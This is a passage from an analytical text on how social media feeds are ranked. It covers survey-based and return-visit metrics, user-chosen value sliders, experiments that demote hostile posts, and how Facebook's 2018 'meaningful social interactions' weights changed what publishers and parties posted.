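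| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, the answer "very likely" raised the predicted probability of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

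To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate p, the probability that a user would call a return likely. They left out neutral answers, which made the predictions worse. The ranking score of each video then changes as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is in between, the score stays the same.

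Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. Videos with p = 0.80 and p = 0.95 both gain 0.05, and a video with p = 0.50 is unaffected. A video with p = 0.36 loses 0.01, while one with p = 0.08 loses 0.15. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would be ones people said they would return for. They aimed for only 60% of demotions to be correct, so about two in five demoted videos could be ones people wanted more of. Because the penalty starts at zero and grows with the model's confidence, videos near the lower threshold lose little if the prediction is wrong.

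In a 14-day A/B test, the new rule produced these changes, among others:

| Outcome | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |

The heading of the paper's table labels the changes as percentages, but the caption and text call them percentage points. Percentage points make no sense for sessions per user, which is not a percentage. They are possible for reported content only if reports made up at least 1.36% of whatever the researchers counted, which would be surprisingly high. Relative percentages are therefore more plausible. If the changes are relative, someone who used to open the app five times a day would open it about one extra time over two years.

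The fall in complaints is more impressive and much more certain. Fewer complaints suggest that people saw fewer videos they disliked, which is a benefit whether or not they came back more often. But the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from demoting videos the platform already had reason to think people would reject.

### Why a good prediction had a small effect

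One reason accuracy rose by five points but sessions by only 0.03% is that the accuracy gain depends on knowing what a person actually answered. In the live test, the system had to guess the answer, largely from behaviour the platform already recorded. If the answer was useful because it contained information that behaviour didn't, the guess would have lacked much of that information.

The answer may also reflect the person more than the video. Suppose Ana opens the app every morning before work and so answers "very likely" whatever she has just watched. Her answer helps predict that she will return tomorrow, but it can't help decide which of two videos to show her. The basic model already included data on her past visits, but not on her plans for the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues could have tested this by asking the same people about several videos and checking whether differences between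 a person's own answers predicted anything.

The failure of "worth your time" can also be interpreted in more than one way. It makes the question a poor choice for predicting visits, but it could also mean that next-day return is a poor measure of value, because people's judgement of whether a video was worth watching apparently had little to do with whether they came back. A single video among hundreds may also be too small a part of someone's day to affect whether they return the next day, however good it was. The accuracy table fits all of these explanations, so it can't show that "likely to return" measures value better than "worth your time" does.

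### Whether returning shows value

Returning to a platform is more deliberate than watching the next video. Tracking retention over long periods has also uncovered problems that were not visible in engagement data, as when Facebook removed some of its signals against clickbait. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users return only if they expect to gain from the visit, although the gain can be almost zero.

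People also return out of habit. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people's use on an ordinary day depended partly on how much they had used the apps before, not just on the value of what they expected to see. Asking people whether they are likely to return doesn't avoid this problem, because they can truthfully say yes while wishing they wouldn't, as a smoker might when asked about buying another packet.

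A person may also return because staying away would leave them worse off, as with the students who used TikTok and Instagram but preferred that neither existed. The count depends on what qualifies as a return. Someone who looks at a feed once every evening and someone who checks it thirty times a day are both daily active users, but the second adds thirty times as many sessions. A company that tries to increase sessions may therefore end up encouraging frequent checking.

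Some valuable visits reduce the need for another. Someone who learns from a video how to stop a tap from dripping may not need another plumbing video for years. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a model in which people return sooner after high-utility items, but heavy use also exhausts their interest. In that model, a longer absence may mean that someone has had enough for now, even though she enjoyed what she saw. A platform that ranked only on how soon people returned would wrongly treat that absence as a sign of a bad experience.

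### Inferring utility from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to separate impulsive returns from worthwhile ones by their timing. They borrow the two selves from Kleinberg and colleagues, but use them to model why users start a session rather than why they continue one. They assume that a moreish session makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a useful session has a weaker initial effect that lasts longer.

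The model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes, where each event temporarily raises the chance of more. A user's rate of visits at any moment is

rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, the sum is over her past sessions, and s is the time since each session. The number α₁ depends on how moreish the session was for her, and α₂ depends on its utility. Each is the expected number of extra visits that the session directly triggers through that channel. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, with β₁ assumed to be larger.

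The table shows how much a purely moreish session (α₁ = 0.4) and a purely useful one (α₂ = 0.4) each add to the rate of visits per day. It uses β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, with time measured in days.

| Time since the session | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 hours | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
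| 2 days | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Both sessions lead directly to 0.4 extra visits on average, so a company that only counted visits would consider them equally good. But 86% of the visits due to the moreish session happen within twelve hours, compared with 39% for the useful one. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could maximise daily active users by making every session so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse. In their model, only the slow part of the return pattern is a measure of value, not the total number of return visits.

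To learn what each user finds useful, the method describes every item by a list of known features and gives each user two lists of weights, one for moreishness and one for utility. It averages the features of the items in a session and uses the weights to convert this average into α₁ and α₂. A standard statistical procedure then finds the weights, decay rates and μ that make the user's observed visit times most probable. The platform can then rank new items using only the utility weights.

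Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this procedure recovers the true values, provided that the model is correct and the two decay rates differ. Two curves that decay at different rates can add up to a given pattern in only one way. If the rates are the same, the platform can estimate only the sum of α₁ and α₂, and it learns no more than it would from ordinary engagement.

The proof needs several other conditions. Sessions must vary enough to test every feature, since a platform can't learn whether someone likes opera without ever offering it. The items shown must also not depend on when the user visited before. This is hard to satisfy in practice, because a platform that chooses items using utility estimated from past visits creates that dependence. Showing randomly chosen items in some sessions would reduce the problem.

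### A test on simulated users

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from their own model, with 1,000 items, ten features and sessions of one to six items. The estimates became more accurate with more data and a wider gap between the decay rates. Ranking on the estimated utility weights achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking on the sum of the utility and moreishness weights, which stood for engagement, achieved little more than half that utility when the two conflicted even slightly. It also did badly when few useful items were available.

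Because the data came from the model, the test shows that the method can find the two components if people behave as assumed, but not that people do behave that way. The amount of data is also a concern, because the experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool similar users, but it would then learn what is useful to the group, and only roughly what is useful to each member.

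Agarwal and colleagues assume that utility lasts longer than temptation. Like the anchor variable in the method of Milli, Belli and Hardt, this assumption makes it possible to identify utility in the data. Without it, one could separate a fast component from a slow one but not tell which was utility. Agarwal and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average even if the model is only approximately correct. But they state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. If a moreish feed builds a habit that lasts for weeks, as the phone experiment suggests, the habit's effect would be counted as utility, and the system would recommend more of the same content.

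A platform could check whether its utility estimates reflect habit rather than usefulness by letting people set limits on the next day's use, as in *Digital Addiction*. If the items with high estimated utility are useful, people who have seen more of them should choose looser limits. If they choose tighter limits but keep coming back, the estimates probably reflect habit.

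## Feeds ranked by values that users or researchers choose

Platforms that rely on surveys or return visits still have to infer what a user wants. A user could instead tell the platform which values her feed should favour. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues describe a system that lets a user reorder the posts X has picked for her by moving sliders for values such as caring or tradition.

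### Nineteen sliders

The sliders are based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used when they found that X's feed departs from its users' values. Schwartz arranges the nineteen values in a circle. Neighboring values share a motive, while opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The circle has four parts: self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), conservation (order, security and tradition), self-enhancement (success, power and wealth) and openness to change (independence and novelty). This structure suits a feed, where ranking some posts higher pushes others lower.

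The language model GPT-4o labels the posts. It receives each post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples hand-labelled by the researchers. It rates each value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked these ratings on 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. The model differed from the average human label by 0.95 points, while a single person differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model therefore labels posts about as well as a typical reader, but readers evidently disagree a lot about which values a post expresses.

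The user sets each slider between −1 and 1, and the system calculates

score = Σ (weight of value × strength of that value in the post)

This has the same form as an engagement score, with values in place of predicted behaviours. Posts with equal scores stay in X's order. Suppose Ana sets caring to 1, societal security to 0.5 and pleasure to −0.25, and leaves the rest at 0. With invented labels, four posts would score as follows:

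| Post | Caring | Societal security | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribute to a retiring nurse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Report of lead in the water | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Video mocking nurses | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Dog clip | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1.25 |

The water report ranks much higher here than it would in a feed ranked by engagement. But the video mocking nurses still ranks above the dog clip, even though Ana put caring first. A post that contradicts a value scores 0, the same as an unrelated post, so the caring slider can raise kind posts but can't push callous ones below neutral ones.

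### Recognising one's own values

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then made four comparisons between two feeds of twenty posts, both drawn from the roughly 270 posts that X had selected for that person. One feed kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more content reflecting that value 76.1% of the time, and 36.8% of them were right in all four comparisons. Guessing would give 50% and about 6%. Participants recognised caring easily (89.7%) but did no better than chance (47.1%) on "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

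In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all nineteen. People who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who changed more. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they really recognised their own about 45% and 23% of the time. Few people care about only one value, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a real product would achieve.

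Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the new order had almost no correlation with X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have almost no correlation with X's order, so the result shows only that the two orders differ, not which is better for the user.

### Posts that express a value and posts that serve it

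Both experiments measured recognition, but a person can recognise that a feed is full of her values without being glad to have it. Schwartz's list includes the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. A stranger's post about the joy of speaking five languages might express this value strongly but teach Ana nothing, while the Portuguese lesson she saved might express no value. She might also learn more about caring for people from a dry post on lifting patients safely than from the tribute to a retiring nurse. Someone who prizes achievement may find a feed of other people's promotions discouraging.

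Sometimes people do want posts that express their values. A tribute can remind a tired nurse why she does the job, and people often enjoy hearing from others who share their commitments. The participants seem to have distinguished somewhat between the values they hold and the values they want to read about. Their slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, which is clearly positive but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the gap will be noise, and some may come from what their feeds already contained.

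A slider setting is a stated preference about a kind of post. Because the user chooses it before she starts scrolling, it may be closer than a click to what she would endorse on reflection. But each participant used the system for only one session, so the experiments can't show whether people would keep choosing such a feed. A simple first test would be to repeat the audit by Milli and colleagues and check whether slider scores predicted people's answers better than engagement scores did.

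### Asking for topics

The controls on large platforms are simpler. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025, according to Leech's *How to train your algorithm*. The feature lists the topics that Instagram's AI has inferred a person likes, and the person can add or remove some. At first it affected only Reels, the app's short videos, but in June 2026 Instagram announced in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* that it also covers the main feed and the Explore page. YouTube has tested a chatbot that takes requests for videos in ordinary language, and Musk promised in September 2025 that people would soon be able to adjust their X feed by asking Grok.

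Threads, Meta's text-based platform, based its Dear Algo feature on a joke among users, who had been addressing requests to the algorithm in their posts. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post and says what she wants to see more or less of, and her feed adjusts for three days. Other users can apply the same request to their own feeds by reposting it. Because requests are public, a person with an eating disorder who wanted to see fewer dieting posts would have to say so where others could read it.

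Meta's *User Control* describes both features as ways to enter preferences for "interest topics". Choosing a topic is different from choosing what the ranking optimises. Suppose Ana asks for more posts about nursing, and the platform doubles their scores. The mocking video goes from 1.0 to 2.0, and an explanation of nurses' new pay scale goes from 0.3 to 0.6. Both move up the feed, but the video still ranks above the explanation because she is more likely to reply to it.

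Engagement also determines what users see after the three days. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says the main algorithm should learn to keep showing the requested posts if a user engages with many of them. Angry replies may count as engagement too.

Ana would need some say over the formula to change the order of the nursing posts. Value sliders give users that say, although in the experiments they could only reorder posts that X's own system had already selected. European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without personalisation, which is a cruder choice. Bluesky, a smaller network, offers the widest choice, with thousands of custom feeds that outside operators run by their own rules.

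Even users who choose a feed may not know how it ranks posts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) audited 1,366 public Bluesky feeds by comparing posts of similar age with identical text but different authors. In 33% of the matched sets, one copy made a feed's top fifty and another did not. Authors whose posts a feed had returned before did better than newcomers, and newcomers with more followers than the competing author still lost 74% of direct comparisons. The audit is an independent test of fairness to authors, but it doesn't show whether readers were better off with the feeds they picked.

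The outside evidence on Instagram's control includes an informal trial in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. The reporter found that changing some topics altered the recommendations surprisingly quickly, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. A better test would delay the requested changes for a random half of the people who ask for them, and ask both halves a week later whether their time was well spent.

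Social Media Today predicted that most people would never use the control, based on what happened with earlier privacy and security settings. It gave no usage figures, but the prediction fits what platforms told Cunningham and colleagues, that few people use such controls. If so, most users would keep the company's default, and their not changing it would be poor evidence that they liked it.

### Moving hostile posts down

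A feed can also serve aims that its user did not choose, such as reducing hostility between political parties. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a ranking objective. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) then tested the idea on X during the 2024 American election campaign, and was published in *Science* in 2025.

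A language model checked every political post for eight features: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, social distance from opponents, and biased judgement of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

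The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X for ten days with a browser extension that did not change their feeds for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one randomly chosen group, which reduced that group's exposure to such posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which increased exposure by 23%.

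Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Moving hostile posts down raised the rating by 2.11 degrees, and adding them lowered it by 2.48. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' partisan feeling. This comparison favors the one-week treatment, because the national trend has lasted for decades and nobody knows whether the experimental effect persists, as Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

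While scrolling, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but the difference had disappeared in the survey after the experiment. The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, while The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both suggest that any loss was small.

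### Posts that both sides approve of

Demoting hostile posts requires somebody to define hostility. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that opposed groups both like. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans approve of post A, while 55% of each party approve of post B. If the parties are the same size, A has the higher average approval, 60% to 55%. A bridging rule that ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates puts B first, 55% to 25%. X's Community Notes uses a similar principle, and shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

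The rule depends on which groups it tries to bridge. A post that insults a small minority could please both parties and rank well.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers, some based on bridging, with 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. The last column below shows each ranker's effect on an index of partisan hostility, in standard deviations.

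| Ranker | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should value | Not significant |
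| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Only Diverse Approval closely fits the definition of bridging, but it relied on a language model's estimates of what average Democrats and Republicans would value. The experiment was too small to distinguish between the rankers, so the result for Diverse Approval doesn't show that ranking by real approval from both sides would fail.

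Across all five rankers, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from participants feeling less warmth towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Support for partisan violence did not detectably change. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 more on X.

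They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was larger with Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), while the ranker that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down had no significant effect on experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other party is "kind of a downer". For Add News, then, the social aim conflicted with the user's own experience.

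### Ana's request

Suppose a government freezes nurses' pay, and Ana asks her feed for posts attacking the party in power. She has thought about the request and stands by it. One post calls the party's voters traitors whom no decent person would befriend, rejects any cooperation with them and dismisses every official figure as a lie. It has four of the eight features, so it counts as hostile. Another post shows how many nurses have left each ward since the freeze.

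A survey model predicts a 90% chance that the user wants the hostile post and a 60% chance that she wants the post about the wards. Ranking by stated preference would put the hostile post first, much as the Twitter feed simulated from survey answers kept people's attacks on their opponents. If the formula subtracts a penalty for hostility, the posts tie at a penalty of 0.3, and any larger penalty puts the post about the wards first.

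If Ana sets the penalty, she will choose zero, and so will most people who enjoy such posts. The rule would then mainly affect users who saw little hostility anyway. The same problem limits what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team can achieve with the optional feeds it is now building for Bluesky. If the company sets the penalty, it can change the political feelings of millions of people without their realising it. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, and the same extension could make people either warmer or colder towards their opponents. If a government sets the penalty, it could be tempted to count criticism of itself as hostility.

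Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a democratic procedure limits how far each user can depart from the rest of the population. Ana could have more hostile posts than most people, but not a feed made up entirely of them. Someone would still have to run the procedure and decide what counts as hostile.

Justifying the penalty as a benefit to Ana would override her considered judgement. The better justification is the interests of the people she might come to despise. Those interests are real, but the experiments found a gain of only about two degrees of warmth. That is a reason for a modest penalty that the platform discloses, but a weak reason for deleting posts. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship. Under a similar rule, Ana could still reach the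 hostile post if she scrolled far enough.

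## How creators, users and companies respond to a new metric

A rule that demotes hostile posts also gives the people who write them a reason to write something else. In the ten-day experiment on X, the people who wrote the posts didn't know that a browser extension had moved them, so they kept posting as before. If X adopted the rule for everyone, people who depend on a large audience would notice which posts were reaching fewer people and adapt. Premise 4 of the argument for alternative metrics concerns what happens after they adapt.

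Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Suppose 100 posts on a platform attract long comment threads, 80 of them good conversations and 20 quarrels. Comments are then decent evidence of value. The platform starts to rank posts by comments, and creators, who find quarrels easier to start than conversations, start 150 more quarrels. Now only 80 of the 250 long threads, or 32%, are good conversations. The platform's model may still predict comments just as accurately, but comments are much weaker evidence of value.

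### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case is Facebook's January 2018 change to its News Feed. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would rank posts higher if it predicted that people would want to discuss them with friends. It would also favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable, and he cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people.

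Facebook introduced its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to measure value to users and, less publicly, to revive engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, according to internal documents described by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Employees feared that users might eventually leave.

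Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that Facebook assigned in early 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations earned 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment was worth 30 points at full value and 9 between strangers, so forty comments from strangers earned a post 360 points, the same as twelve at full value.

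The team had little more than a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction. The team also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how much feedback encouraged people to post again.

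Both kinds of evidence mainly concern people who post and comment. A user may value a comment from her sister, but her answer wouldn't show whether the hundreds of people who scroll past a quarrel are glad to have seen it. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made a similar criticism when she told Metz that the internal document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts. A weight based on how much feedback encourages posting also measures what keeps Facebook supplied with posts, which may have little to do with the posts' value to readers.

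### What publishers and parties did

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

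He had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own staff found a similar pattern that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and so did links to many of the 13 other publishers and websites they examined. This is a correlation, and a shocking story could attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. Either way, publishers had a reason to run such stories.

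Political parties told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led them to change what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties might welcome an excuse for negative campaigning, and nobody compared them with parties whose posts Facebook still ranked in the old way. Still, the complaints came from several countries and fit the incentives that the new ranking created.

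The effect on users is harder to establish. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and that many felt their feeds had got worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction had risen slightly after the change. According to an internal memo, people also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant ones. Showing more posts from friends may well have helped users while the points for comments and reshares hurt them, and a single satisfaction score for the whole change can't separate the two effects.

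Facebook tested three versions of the scale on some of its users before the launch. These tests could measure how readers reacted to existing posts, but they would have missed most of the reaction from publishers. If only a small fraction of a newspaper's readers see the new ranking, the newspaper gets nearly all of its traffic under the old one and has little reason to change its headlines.

### How Facebook revised the weights

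From 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave an angry reaction the weight of five likes, the same as the other new emoji reactions. Facebook cut this to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020 and to zero that autumn (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. People also used the button to object to a post, as Zuckerberg once suggested in a public comment, and their objections led the ranking system to show more posts like it.

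Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that this account dwells on anger although all five new reactions had the same weight. The totals partly support the objection. Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion from "love". But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, where they could matter a lot, and comments earned far more points than any emoji.

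People exploited other weights more crudely. Until autumn 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as fifteen likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. The weight on live video could reach 600. Scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so a post that Facebook considered harmful could stay at the top even after Facebook halved its score.

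The results of setting the angry reaction's weight to zero are better evidence about the weights than any of the complaints. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook didn't change. The company had spent at least a year debating a change that didn't measurably reduce engagement. Some of the delay came from reluctance to treat one emotion differently from another. Metz adds that the team asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

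A proposed change to reshares met more resistance. Facebook gave extra points to posts that it expected a long chain of users to share and comment on. Removing these points for civic and health information reduced false content in early tests, and the company made this change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but unwilling to launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the metric in dispute. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

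Facebook disputed much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since earlier versions of the ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had continually refined it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the parties' complaint that the ranking had changed what they posted. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) didn't discuss the 2018 weights, but he denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research and said that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits.

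### Choosing weights when creators respond

Could Facebook have chosen better weights in advance? *Choosing the Right Weights*, the paper that also tested weights on links shared on Facebook, contains a model of how creators respond. Two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has made an item that the user would value more on reflection. For each behaviour, such as a like or a comment,

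prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias is the user's tendency to engage with an item for reasons other than its value, and noise is the error in the platform's prediction. Effort is whatever a creator does to attract the behaviour without improving the item, such as writing a misleading title. Each creator wants to rank first but also wants to avoid the cost of the effort, which rises with its square. Milli and colleagues prove that both creators then settle on the same amount:

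effort on a behaviour = f × weight / cost of manipulating it

Here f measures how easily a small change in score would change the order. Both creators make the same effort, so the difference between their scores doesn't change, and the better item ranks first as often as it would if neither had made any effort. So the best weight on a behaviour for the user is still its value-faithfulness divided by its variance, however easy the behaviour is to manipulate.

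Creators waste more effort when a metric gives more weight to signals that are easy to manipulate. Suppose two creators compete for the top rank, and likes and comments both have a value-faithfulness and a variance of 1, but comments are four times as easy to manipulate. The best weights for the user are 0.5 each. The better item then ranks first 84% of the time, and both creators put four times as much effort into attracting comments as into attracting likes. With weights of 0.8 on likes and 0.2 on comments, wasted effort falls by almost 40%, but the better item ranks first only 80% of the time because a score that depends mostly on one signal averages out less of the noise.

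The result for users depends on both creators finding it equally hard to raise their comment predictions. Suppose the creator of the worse item is shameless and raises her prediction by 3 more than her rival does. With equal weights, this adds 1.5 to her score and turns her rival's average lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.5, so the better item ranks first only 31% of the time. Going negative may have been about as hard for one Polish party as for another, but a hospital that posts about vaccines can't pick fights as freely as an anonymous page can.

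Milli and colleagues also assume that effort doesn't change an item's value, and note that their result would fail if effort improved the item. The result should also fail if effort makes the item worse, as when a party replaces its policy proposals with insults. Two rivals' efforts could then cancel out in the ranking but still leave every reader with a worse feed. Facebook's experience suggests that manipulability deserves some weight for users' sake too, although engineers can't use the model to determine how much.

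### Users who train their feeds

Users respond to a ranking as well, and many try to teach the feed what to show them. The listener in Shirali's example, who wants calm music but is tempted by a favourite singer, does so by turning the singer down, at some cost to her enjoyment now. If most other users want the singer, so that the platform offers him by default, refusing pays off only if

number of recommendations she looks ahead > b / (b − a)

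where b is what a calm session is worth to her and a is what a session with the singer is worth. If b is 5 and a is 4, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If a is 4.5, she has to look more than ten ahead, because the improvement is smaller and takes longer to repay the cost. A user who is less patient does better, by her own impatient standard, to accept whatever the platform offers.

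A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 0.1, and that sessions with the singer last ten songs while calm sessions last four. Shirali's formula, with a = 4, then implies that she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five. Pressing the button identifies her as someone who wants calm music, so she no longer has to refuse every session with the singer to show this. The platform responds even though it optimizes only for listening time, because she has also committed to accepting the singer less often.

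Steering is harder in practice than in the model, where users know exactly what each session is worth to them and stick to their plan, and the platform knows the strategy of every type of user. A real user who taps "not interested" can't easily tell whether the tap had any effect. People with weak self-control have the most to gain from steering, but they may find it hardest to turn down a tempting video for the sake of later ones.

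Some users try to change what other people see in their feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose. Some do this to help creators whose work they believe a platform suppresses. The paper also models a platform that learns only the strongest patterns of taste among its users, as many recommender systems do to save data and computing time. In this model, users with unusual tastes get popular items that they don't want.

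Suppose, in an invented example, that 10,000 users divide evenly among 100 popular books. Each rates one book 5 and the rest 0. Another 25 users like only one obscure novel, which they also rate 5. In this simple case, the strength of a pattern is the rating times the square root of the number of people who share it:

strength of each popular pattern = 5 × √100 = 50

strength of the obscure pattern = 5 × √25 = 25

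If the platform ignores everything below 30, it never recommends the novel to the 25 people who would love it. Now one fan of each popular book agrees to rate the novel 4. The condition in the paper guarantees that all the patterns the platform needs have a strength of at least

√(25 × 5² + 100 × 4² − 200) = 45

where the 200 allows for overlap with the campaigners' own tastes. The platform now recommends the novel to its 25 fans. The campaigners still get their own favourites, because they rated those higher. If all 100 campaigners had been fans of the same popular book, the overlap would have been so large that the theorem would guarantee nothing.

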